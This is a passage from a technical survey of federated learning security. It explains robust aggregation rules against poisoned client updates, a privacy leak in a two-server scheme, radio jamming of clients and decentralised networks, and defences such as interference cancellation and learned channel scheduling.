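where $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of those nearest updates. The server then uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. In the ten-client example, each score covers seven neighbours. A client that sent 1.0 scores 0.08, the one that sent 0.8 scores 0.32, and the attacker scores about 2,788, so Krum selects 1.0.

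The score must leave out the most distant updates. If the server counted all distances, one malicious client could send a huge value that drags the mean of all updates far away, and an accomplice could send that mean, which always has the smallest sum of squared distances.

The original proof for Krum shows that the update it chooses points, on average, broadly in the direction of the true gradient $g$. The proof requires $n>2f+2$ and honest updates drawn independently from one distribution around $g$. These updates must also be close to $g$ relative to its length, and how close depends on $n$ and $f$. For $n=100$ clients, $f=20 of them malicious, the typical distance from $g$ must be less than about 1/36 of the length of $g$. Larger training batches help to meet this condition, but it fails near the end of training, when $g$ approaches zero. Inner product manipulation works in that situation.

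*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a different bound for a slightly modified Krum. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest mean is at most

$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared distance of honest updates from that mean. The factor is 8 for 20 malicious clients out of 100, and it is still 6 when there are none. Krum can therefore miss the honest mean even when nobody attacks, because it discards all updates but one.

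The server must also choose $f$ without knowing how many clients are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum with an estimate in place of the true number.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens any that is too long. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, recommend centred clipping, which measures length from a guess $v$ at the honest average:

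$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-v\|}\right)$$

No client can move the result further than $\tau/n$ from $v$. Suppose $v=1.0$ and $\tau=0.2$ in the ten-client example. The honest values stay the same, −19 becomes 0.8, and the result is 0.98. With $\tau=2$, −19 becomes −1 and the result is 0.8.

The same three researchers proved in other work that, when the malicious share $\delta$ is at most 10%, the expected squared distance between this result and the honest average is at most a constant times $\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Unlike Krum's bound, this one falls to zero when there are no attackers. But the right $\tau$ depends on $\rho$, which the server does not know and which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple formula for $\tau$ in their experiments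 and left the problem of setting it automatically open.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on root data of its own, such as 100 hand-labelled images. In each round this gives a reference update $g_0$. The server then computes a trust score for each client from the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own:

$$TS_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

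The score is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles or further apart. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the server's update is (1, 0), and an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), which gets a score of 0.8. An attacker who sends (−10, 0) gets a score of zero. If the attacker sends (6, −8) instead, the score is 0.6 and the server shortens the update to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is then about (0.71, 0), so the attacker has cancelled the honest client's change to the second weight, even though it gained nothing from the length of its update.

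The guarantee for FLTrust holds for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, a single training step per client in each round, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound on the remaining error grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of model weights and $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples. For a million weights and 100 examples this factor is 100, so the theorem guarantees little for such a model. The bound also doesn't improve as more honest clients join.

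The experiments were more encouraging. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%, while FLTrust's error stayed at 4% under every attack tested. This held even when Cao and colleagues adapted an attack to FLTrust and made 60% of the clients malicious. However, their adaptive attack set its direction separately in each round. PoisonedFL, which keeps the same direction throughout training, later defeated FLTrust in tests by PoisonedFL's inventors, but not in tests by Mouri and colleagues.

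### How small shifts add up

A robust rule can limit the harm in each round and still let the model drift. Suppose training is almost finished, and the honest changes to a weight are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The attacker sends −0.2, and the trimmed mean is −0.025 instead of 0. As the weight drifts, the honest clients begin to correct it. If they correct a tenth of the error in each round, the drift stops when that correction equals 0.025. The weight is then off by 0.25, ten times the shift in a single round. A weaker correction would allow a larger error.

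Clients can send a running average of their gradients, known as momentum. This averages out the noise from individual batches, so honest updates vary less and an attacker has a narrower range in which to go unnoticed. An average that puts 90% of its weight on its previous value and 10% on the newest gradient covers roughly the last ten gradients. Momentum does not remove differences between honest updates that come from the clients' data.

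### Honest clients that look malicious

The guarantees of Yin and colleagues, the original one for Krum and the one for FLTrust all assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. When their distributions differ, there may be no typical client, and the output of a robust rule can be far from the honest mean. For example, if 11 of 21 honest clients send −1 and the other 10 send +1, the mean is close to zero, but the median is −1 and Krum returns either −1 or +1.

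Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. In the first experiment, 20 clients held different digits, some digits were much rarer than others, and there was no attack. In the second, all digits were equally common, but 5 of the 25 clients were malicious and sent copies of one honest client's update. This mimic attack needs no false data, but it gives one client's data too much weight, and a server cannot distinguish the copies from honest updates.

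They proposed a remedy called bucketing, which puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The table gives accuracy in both experiments with and without bucketing in groups of two.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, groups of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
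| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without grouping, the median did worse than plain averaging even with no attackers, because the resulting model learned only the most common digits. When the data were IID, the median reached 97.7% accuracy.

Grouping makes the inputs more alike, but one malicious client spoils its whole group. With 25 clients in groups of two, five attackers can spoil 5 of the 13 groups, or 38%. The guarantee for Krum with bucketing requires that less than 25% of groups be spoiled, which may be why Krum recovered least. Centred clipping did well throughout. Plain averaging did slightly better under the mimic attack, but a single extreme update can still corrupt its result.

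No aggregation rule can always tell a malicious client from an honest one with rare data. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for nine clients' data, but a tenth client's updates put it at 10. The right value is 0 if the tenth client is malicious, and 1, the mean of all ten, if it is honest. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however many rounds it runs.

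Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Let $\zeta^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. Whatever the training method, there are cases in which the gradient $\nabla F$ at the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb E\|\nabla F\|^2\ \ge\ C\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. At the best model the gradient would be zero. The limit doubles if the malicious share doubles, and quadruples if the honest clients' gradients differ twice as much. In the example, let each client's loss be half the squared distance from its preferred value, so that the gradient equals the distance from the right answer. If all ten clients are honest, $\zeta^2=9$. With $\delta=0.1$, $\delta\zeta^2$ is then 0.9, and the unavoidable squared gradient is 0.5², or 0.25.

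This is a worst case. According to the same paper, training can still reach the best model if the honest clients' gradients grow more alike as training proceeds and agree completely at the end. This happens when the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, because every client's gradient then reaches zero at the same point. Malicious updates also become easier to spot late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues think the condition holds in most realistic settings. It cannot hold exactly if clients attach different labels to the same input, as keyboard users do when they finish the same phrase with different words.

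### Newer filters

Recent defences often sort updates into clusters and classify one as honest. Some always form two clusters and keep the larger one. This discards honest updates in rounds without an attack, and keeps malicious ones if attackers are the majority.

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both errors by assuming that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. The server first projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It measures the distances between the known honest clients' updates in this plane and uses one of the shorter distances as the clustering radius. It then groups updates that lie in dense regions, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. The server treats the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the one nearest to them, as honest.

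Updates from honest clients with unusual data may lie outside that cluster. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points along the cluster's edge, and the server clusters again. The artificial points can connect an isolated honest update to the cluster. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest cluster.

The main image tests used 20 clients, of which 2 or 12 were malicious. Each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. FLGuardian, another recent defence, clusters updates separately for each layer of the network.

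| Rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough*, 2 malicious | Min-Max, 2 malicious | *A Little Is Enough*, 12 malicious | Min-Max, 12 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
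| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

With 12 malicious clients, only EnCAgg kept the model useful, and most of that advantage probably comes from its use of some clients known to be honest. The artificial points contributed little. In a news-recommendation test, removing them lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while removing the projection lowered it by about 0.7. The paper does not report how the images were divided among clients, so the table doesn't show how well EnCAgg works on strongly non-IID data.

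The projection also lets an attacker hide a malicious update by making it match the honest ones in the two visible directions and differ from them in all the others. Zhang and colleagues tested such an adaptive attack, and EnCAgg kept 97.5% accuracy with 10% of clients malicious and 94.7% with 60%. The attack was mild, however, since plain averaging still reached 95.5% and 73.1%.

### Checking updates that the server cannot read

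All these rules need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Some schemes therefore compare the updates while they are encrypted. *ByzSecAgg* (2023), for example, builds a secure aggregation protocol around a rule like Krum, whose guarantee again requires $n>2f+2$.

Privacy and resistance to poisoning are hard to combine correctly. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found a serious leak in ShieldFL, a scheme designed to provide both. ShieldFL uses two servers that must not collude, each holding part of the decryption key. To compare a client's update with the last global update, the first server adds the same random mask to both while they are still encrypted. The second server then decrypts the masked updates and computes their similarity.

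Suppose one entry of the client's update is 5, the matching entry of the global update is 2, and the mask added to both is 40. The second server receives 45 and 42. It cannot recover either original number from these, but it can compute their difference, 3. It can do this for every entry and every client. Every client receives the global update, so one dishonest client can pass it to the server, which can then reconstruct everyone's updates. Researchers had already found leaks in two similar schemes, PEFL and LSFL.

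Using a different mask for each update would stop the leak, but Wu and colleagues show that it would also make the computed similarity wrong. They mask the results of the calculation instead of the inputs. The first server uses a form of encryption that allows multiplication, so it can multiply matching entries without decrypting them. It then adds a random mask to each product. If the updates are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the products are 3 and 8, and masks of 10 and 20 turn them into 13 and 28. The second server sees only these masked results and returns their sum, 41. The first server subtracts the sum of the masks, 30, and gets the correct inner product, 11.

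The repaired scheme still needs two servers that do not collude and a trusted centre that issues the keys. A single malicious server can falsify the result, though it cannot read the updates. Encryption also does not solve the problem of unusual data. In each round, the scheme takes the update least similar to the last global update as its example of poisoning and gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble it, even when there is no attack and the example comes from an honest client.

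## What can a radio jammer do to federated learning?

Robust aggregation can only judge updates that arrive. A jammer keeps them, or the global model, from arriving at all.

### How interference blocks a transmission

A receiver can decode a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else it picks up at the same moment. Engineers measure this with the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio:

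$$\text{SINR}=\frac{S}{I+N}$$

Here $S$ is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, $I$ is the power of the interference and $N$ is the power of the background noise. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) treats a transmission as lost when the ratio is below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5, a client's signal reaches the server with power 20, and the noise has power 1. The ratio is 20, so the server receives the update. A jammer that adds interference with power 4 lowers the ratio to 20 / (4 + 1) = 4, and the server loses the update. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the same jammer twice as far away adds interference with power 1. The ratio is then 20 / (1 + 1) = 10, and the server receives the update.

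To block a transmission, a jammer has to drown out the signal at the receiver, which is the server for an uplink and the client for a downlink. Shi and Sagduyu assume that clients transmit at separate times or on separate frequencies, so a jammer can single out one client's uplink. The server sends the global model to all clients in one broadcast, so blocking only one client's downlink requires interference that is strong at that client and weak at the others.

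In one proposed design, all clients transmit at once and their analogue signals add up in the air. *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* (2022) notes that these signals are vulnerable to jamming because they lack coding and encryption. Interference would distort the sum of all updates instead of removing one of them, whereas most studies assume that an update arrives either intact or not at all.

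### Losing an uplink and losing a downlink

If a jammer blocks a client's uplink, the global model misses anything that can be learned only from that client's data. In Shi and Sagduyu's simulations, if the jammer blocks the downlink, the client keeps training its own old model and sends the result to the server, which averages it with the other clients' models.

A model with a single weight shows why the second case can be worse. Suppose each client moves its starting weight a fifth of the way towards the value that best fits its own data in each round. That value is 1 for nine clients and 3 for the tenth. Without jamming, the shared weight settles at 1.2, the mean of the ten values. If a jammer blocks the tenth client's uplink in every round, the shared weight settles at 1.0.

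If the jammer blocks the tenth client's downlink instead, that client keeps training from its own previous weight, which soon reaches 3. It then sends 3 every round, while the others move only a fifth of the way from the shared weight to 1. The shared weight settles at about 1.71. The tenth client is honest, but its influence on the result has grown from 10% to about 36%.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two neural networks works much better when they started from the same weights. A client without a downlink no longer starts from the same weights as the others, which makes averaging its network with theirs less effective.

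*FedAR* (2024) measures the harm from outdated updates. One of five clients stopped taking part, and the server kept reusing that client's last update. The more rounds the client had missed, the less this update contributed to the global model's accuracy, and after six missed rounds its contribution was negative.

Random transmission errors also do more harm on the downlink, though for a different reason. Qu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, flipped random bits in the transmitted models of a five-client system. When clients sent the changes in their weights, training tolerated errors in one uplink bit in ten, but in only one downlink bit in 10,000. Errors in different clients' updates fall in different places, so averaging dilutes them, whereas a corrupted global model affects all later training. The formula that Qu and colleagues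 derived for the ratio of the two tolerable error rates is

$$\frac{\text{downlink}}{\text{uplink}}=\frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{r_\Delta}{r_w}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of clients, $r_\Delta$ is the range of the changes and $r_w$ is the range of the weights. In their tests, $r_\Delta$ was about a tenth of $r_w$, which gives 1/1,000, as observed. When clients sent full weights instead, the uplink tolerated errors in only one bit in 1,000.

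### One jammer against ten sensors

Shi and Sagduyu simulated ten radio sensors at random positions. The sensors learned to distinguish two ways of encoding bits in a radio wave, which could help 5G networks share a frequency band with radar. Each sensor had 1,000 samples, and the classifier was a small neural network with 14,626 parameters. In each of 100 rounds, the server took a plain average of the ten models. Without jamming, the global model classified 94.4% of 1,000 test samples correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

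They then blocked one link of one client in every round, assuming at first that jamming always succeeds. The table lists the clients by the accuracy their local models reached without an attack.

| Client | Local accuracy, no attack | Global accuracy, uplink jammed | Global accuracy, downlink jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 90.2% | 95.1% |
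| 1 | 89.8% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 89.3% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| 9 | 82.7% | 93.7% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 84.8% | 96.2% |

Blocking an uplink did the most harm at client 8, which had the least accurate local model. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that a client with low accuracy probably has unusual data, which the global model can learn from only if the client's updates arrive. Blocking a downlink did the most harm at client 3, which had the most accurate local model. They argue that accurate clients help training converge quickly, so cutting them off from the global model slows training the most.

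These explanations fit the extreme results in the table better than the rest. Clients 4 and 10 had equally accurate local models, but blocking one client's downlink lowered global accuracy to 68.1%, while blocking the other's left it at 95.1%. Two of the five most accurate clients were among the five whose blocked downlinks lowered global accuracy most, which is about what chance would produce.

Blocking the downlink of client 8 even raised accuracy, to 96.2%. Client 8's unusual data may have gained influence, as the tenth client's did in the single-weight example. The rise could also be due to chance. A score near 94% on 1,000 test samples has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the paper gives only one figure for each case, without reporting how much results vary between runs.

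A real attacker could not try out each client in advance. In the practical attack, the jammer listens for three rounds, averages the client models it overhears and measures how far each is from that average. It then blocks the uplink of the client whose model is furthest from the average, or the downlink of the client whose model is nearest. Blocking one uplink this way lowered accuracy to 91.4%, and blocking one downlink lowered it to 63.1%, while blocking clients at random had little effect. Encryption would stop the jammer from reading the models, but Shi and Sagduyu suggest that the jammer could still estimate their accuracy from the sensors' behaviour if the sensors use the models to decide when to transmit.

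The jammer also has to keep blocking the same client to lower accuracy much. Accuracy fell to 63.1% with a fixed target, but stayed at 93.5% when the jammer changed targets while still blocking one downlink per round on average. A client that receives the global model even occasionally can start again from the shared weights. The paper's introduction attributes the lower accuracy to changing targets, but its results table shows the opposite.

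Ranking the clients again in every round backfired too, leaving accuracy at 94.1%. Shi and Sagduyu attribute this to the attack distorting the later rankings. A client without a downlink drifts away from the average, so a jammer that always blocks the client nearest the average will probably switch to another and let the first recover.

Uplink jamming did more harm when it reached more clients. In another test, six of the ten clients needed two rounds to train, so the jammer had to block each of them only every second round. With a budget of four blocked uplinks per round, the jammer could then cover up to seven clients, and it lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 72.3%.

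### What a real system would change

The fall to 63.1% happens only if the server averages every model it receives, however outdated. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a different system, which Google built for Android phones. Its server ignores phones that do not respond or report in time, and abandons the round if too few report. A phone that cannot receive the current global model has nothing to train, so jamming its downlink deprives the server of only one update. A jammer would have to block many phones to stop the round.

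The attack also has to succeed every time. In the same paper, Shi and Sagduyu simulated a jammer that succeeded 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the client. Accuracy was 76.7% even when the jammer attacked seven uplinks and seven downlinks in each round. This did less harm than completely blocking one downlink, probably because clients recovered whenever a global model got through. The simulations also leave out retransmission. Ordinary radio links resend what the receiver failed to decode, which gives a client several chances in each round.

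In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) jammed clients' uplinks on a real 5G test network with three clients. When the server waited for every client, jamming mainly slowed training. The average round went from 44 to 243 seconds for a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and from 26 to 195 seconds for a recurrent network, which processes sequences. Training as a whole took about two and a half times as long. The convolutional network's final accuracy was 89.4% with jamming and 89.2% without it, and the recurrent network's was 90.5% with jamming and 91.8% without it.

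Shuvo and colleagues also tested a server that changes the global model as soon as any update arrives. Jamming no longer held up training, but it delayed some updates, so the server combined outdated updates with newer ones. After one short burst of jamming, the recurrent network's error kept rising for about 15 more updates before it fell again. Accuracy ended at 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming. Longer jamming raised the convolutional network's error much more. These measurements confirm that outdated updates can do harm in a real network, but they show nothing like the lasting 31-point loss in the simulation.

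Uplink losses can still do lasting damage if only a few clients have examples of something the model needs to learn. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), Severi, Jagielski and colleagues simulated 60 to 100 clients and averaged four runs for each result. In one experiment, 60 clients learned to sort texts into 14 categories, and only 15 clients had examples of the category under attack.

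The attacker joined as a client, so it received every global model. For 30 rounds it watched the encrypted traffic and recorded which clients took part when the model got better at the target category. It then dropped all further updates from the five clients that seemed to help most. Accuracy on the category fell from 53% to 6%, while dropping updates from five random clients left it at 54%. The same attack on a digit-recognition model lowered accuracy on the target digit only from 80% to 78%.

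An operator could easily miss such an attack, because accuracy over all categories fell by only about 1% across the experiments with encrypted traffic. These results support Shi and Sagduyu's explanation for uplinks, since the damage came from losing data that few other clients had. However, Severi and colleagues point out that a jammer has to be near its victims. Blocking five phones in five cities would take five jammers, whereas an attacker who controls a router might reach many clients at once.

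### Cutting a network without a server

In decentralised federated learning, nodes rely on their neighbours to pass on what more distant nodes have learned. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that jamming can isolate nodes and break the network apart. They add that if the nodes also run a blockchain, jamming can keep honest participants from adding blocks.

A cut is a set of links whose removal splits a network into parts that cannot reach each other. A minimum cut is the smallest such set. If only two links join two groups of ten nodes, a jammer can split the network by blocking both, even though dozens of other links still work. Each group then learns only from its own data. If the blocked links do not form a cut, models still travel by other routes, and training mainly slows down.

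*Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek, 2023) used the same classifier with 20 nodes at random positions and tested two kinds of attacker. The first could block any ten links, about a quarter of the total, in both directions. The second had two jammers of limited range and could block up to 20 links, each in one direction. Both attackers started with links in the minimum cut, and the second placed its jammers to cover the nodes at the ends of those links.

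| Attack | Rounds until accuracy levelled off | Least accurate node | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 497 | 94.00% | 94.94% |
| Any ten links, both directions, minimum cut first | 571 | 54.70% | 89.68% |
| Two jammers, minimum cut first | At least 1,000 | 51.10% | 76.77% |
| Two jammers, nodes with fewest neighbours first | At least 1,000 | 50.60% | 76.44% |
| Two jammers, random choice | 842 | 87.50% | 93.04% |
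| All links blocked | At least 1,000 | 50.00% | 71.95% |

Two well-placed jammers removed most of the benefit of learning together. Blocking links to the nodes with the fewest neighbours, which are the easiest to isolate, worked as well as blocking the minimum cut, and the attacker avoids the heavy computation needed to find that cut in a large network.

The attacker with limited range did more harm than the one that could block any link, although both blocked the same number of transmissions. Shi and colleagues explain that an attacker doesn't always need to block both directions of a link. A node that cannot receive is already cut off from the other nodes' data, so also blocking what it sends uses half of the attacker's budget. Such a node may also keep sending its outdated model to its neighbours, as a client does when it loses its downlink.

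This may explain their results for a cross-shaped network of nine nodes. One-way jamming lowered the nodes' average accuracy from 84.30% to 64.14%, while blocking every link lowered it only to 80.37%. Partial communication was therefore worse than none, though this is a single result from a very small network.

Random losses do far less harm. *Federated Learning for Distributed Spectrum Sensing in NextG Communication Networks* (Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek, 2022) reports an earlier simulation with the same classifier, in which half of all transmissions among 20 sensors were dropped at random. Average accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 92.2% when every transmission arrived. A link that fails half the time has only about a one in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so random losses rarely isolate a node for long.

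Breaking up the network matters less once the nodes have learned from each other. In *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption*, Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024) trained 100 nodes to recognise handwritten digits and removed the ten most central ones partway through, for example when average accuracy reached 70%, 75% or 80%. The network split into one large group, several small ones and many isolated nodes. Accuracy barely fell in the largest group, and even isolated nodes lost only 10–20%. They kept much of what they had learned earlier, helped by further training on a few images of their own. Accuracy was much lower when the network split at the start.

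A jammer that arrives late may therefore achieve little. The comparison is inexact because Palmieri and colleagues removed nodes completely, whereas a jammed node can keep sending an outdated model. Every remaining node also had examples of all ten digits, so the split left every group with data on the whole task.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) simulated jamming among 100 moving vehicles, using the same task as the study of backdoors in vehicle networks. Average accuracy was 80.04% without jamming. Isolating the ten vehicles with the most accurate models lowered it only to 79.76%, and isolating 50 lowered it to 74.12%. With all links cut, each vehicle learned alone and the average was 68.11%. The worst vehicle's accuracy fell from 70.34% to 47.20%, but figures for single vehicles are unreliable because each had only 36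 test messages on average, and some had as few as three.

An attacker would not normally know which vehicles have the most accurate models, but it could observe by radio which ones have the most neighbours. Isolating the 70 vehicles with the most neighbours lowered average accuracy to 69.0%, slightly below the 71.9% that resulted from isolating the 70 with the most accurate models.

Poisoning the same 70 well-connected vehicles did much more damage than jamming them. When the attacker flipped all their labels, average accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to guessing. A jammed vehicle loses the benefit of sharing models, but it can still learn from its own correct data. Jamming the poisoned vehicles as well raised accuracy slightly, to 56.0%, probably because it kept some of the poisoned models from spreading. In another test, jamming added to the damage. Flipping the labels of 47 vehicles lowered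 accuracy to 66.2%, and isolating 25 vehicles at the same time lowered it to 48.4%.

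## How can training withstand jamming, alone or combined with poisoning?

Some defences against jamming suppress the interference at the radio receiver, some move transmissions to a time or channel that the jammer has left free, and others change the training so that it can handle updates that arrive late or not at all.

### Cancelling the interference

A receiver with several antennas can cancel a jammer's signal if the signal's direction is known. Suppose a server has two antennas half a wavelength apart. A jammer straight ahead is equally far from both, so both pick up the same interference $j$. A client in line with the antennas is half a wavelength further from one than from the other, so its signal $s$ reaches them with opposite signs. One antenna receives $j+s$ and the other $j-s$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $2s$, however strong the jammer is.

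*R-SFLLM* (Djuhera, Andrei and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models trained by split federated learning. Each client runs only the model's first layer, which represents words as lists of numbers called embeddings. For every batch of text, the client sends the embeddings to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the gradient the client needs to update its layer.

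If a jammer distorts the embeddings and the server uses them anyway, the model trains on false inputs. An outsider can then poison the model without controlling any client. This depends on the corrupted data getting through. Ordinary digital links add a check value to each packet and discard packets that fail the check, which would turn the corruption into a loss. Djuhera and colleagues assume that the errors reach the training, and prove that they change the loss by at most

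$$\tau\sqrt{M}+cM$$

on average. Here $M$ is the mean squared error of the transmission, $\tau$ is the greatest length that the training allows for a gradient, and $c$ depends on $\tau$ and the model. The bound applies to a single calculation of the loss, so it does not predict the finished model's accuracy, but it does justify fighting the jammer at the radio layer.

The defence assumes that sensing functions planned for 6G networks will report the directions the jamming comes from. The system treats each direction as a source of strong interference, so it does not need to know what the jammer transmits. It splits the frequencies and times into 896 blocks, and the three clients take turns planning their transmissions. Each client ranks the blocks by the signal quality it could achieve, given the jamming and the other clients' plans, and keeps the best 298. For each block, it aims its antenna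 beam to get the strongest signal relative to the interference. The clients repeat this until their plans stop changing, which takes fewer than five passes on average.

Each client divides its power among its blocks by a rule called water-filling:

$$p_b=\max\left(0,\ \mu-\frac{1}{\lambda_b}\right)$$

where $p_b$ is the power for block $b$, $\lambda_b$ is the block's quality, and the client sets $\mu$ so that the powers add up to its budget. With a budget of 2 and blocks of quality 4, 1 and 0.2, $\mu$ is 1.625 and the powers are 1.375, 0.625 and 0. The client sends nothing in the worst block.

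In the simulations, the server had 16 antennas and each client had 8. The jammer had 64 antennas and about 300 times the power of a client. It had full information about the system and chose its signal to do the most harm. The clients trained BERT and RoBERTa, language models already trained on large amounts of text, on five tasks. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and the F1 score for the last two. The F1 score combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

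| Task | BERT, no jamming | BERT, jammed | BERT, jammed with defence | RoBERTa, no jamming | RoBERTa, jammed | RoBERTa, jammed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 91.9% | 50.9% | 92.3% | 93.2% | 50.9% | 93.0% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 87.9% | 50.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 87.1% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 80.8% | 35.4% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 33.2% | 82.5% |
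| Find names in news | 92.2% | 10.1% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 9.7% | 89.5% |
| Find unusual names, little data | 58.5% | 26.3% | 51.7% | 54.1% | 23.1% | 43.7% |

Under jamming, the models did no better than guessing on the first three tasks. The defence cut each client's transmission error by a factor of more than 1,000 and restored most of the performance, except where data were scarce. RoBERTa recovered less than BERT, partly because the defence maximises the total data rate without sharing it fairly among clients, so one client's transmission error was 2.8 times another's. RoBERTa was also more sensitive to the noise.

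In one test without the defence, jamming one of the three clients ruined the shared BERT model. The system used plain federated averaging, so a robust aggregation rule might have limited the damage. A cruder jammer that spread its power evenly did less harm. On the news task, BERT reached an F1 score of 51% and RoBERTa 21%, and the defence worked as well as before.

The simulated geometry favoured the defence, because the clients' signals arrived from between −10° and 10° and the jammer's from between 15° and 25°, with no overlap. An antenna array that blocks signals from one direction also blocks any client in that direction, so a jammer between a client and the server would be much harder to cancel. The simulations also did not include jamming on the downlink.

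### Learning when and where to transmit

A device that can't suppress the interference may be able to avoid it. In *DRL-Based Dynamic Channel Access and SCLAR Maximization for Networks Under Jamming*, Basit, Rahim and colleagues (2024) simulated a device that learns when to transmit on a channel it shares with other devices and a jammer. In each time slot, its action is to send or to hold. The state consists of the devices' recent actions, the receiver's acknowledgements and the data rates achieved. The reward is a measure of all devices' data rates, multiplied by a factor from this table:

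| Slot | Device sends | Device holds |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 | −10 |
| Another device is sending | −5 | 5 |
| Jammed | −10 | 5 |

The device uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 10 and the best estimate in the new state is 5, then with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × (10 + 4.5 − 2) = 3.25.

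A table of such estimates becomes unmanageable when there are many states. In the simulations, the version with a table never settled on a good policy, but the version that approximated the estimates with a deep neural network did. Basit and colleagues tested only communication, not federated training. Their jammer repeated the same pattern in every frame of slots, so the device only had to learn a fixed schedule. They also assumed that the device's acknowledgements always got through.

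Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on federated training, in *MAB-Based Channel Scheduling for Asynchronous Federated Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*. They used a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent chooses repeatedly among the same options and learns how often each one yields a reward. The agent is the server, which chooses a different radio channel for each client. Its reward is the number of updates that arrive. It keeps a record of each channel's past successes instead of tracking a changing state.

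The aim is to keep clients' updates fresh. A client's age is 1 in a round when its update arrives and rises by 1 in every round when the update doesn't. The average age is 2 on a channel that works half the time and 5 on one that works a fifth of the time.

The first of two algorithms is for channels whose quality stays constant for a while and then changes abruptly. The server gives channel $i$ the score

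$$\tilde\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{3\log(t-\tau)}{2D_i}}$$

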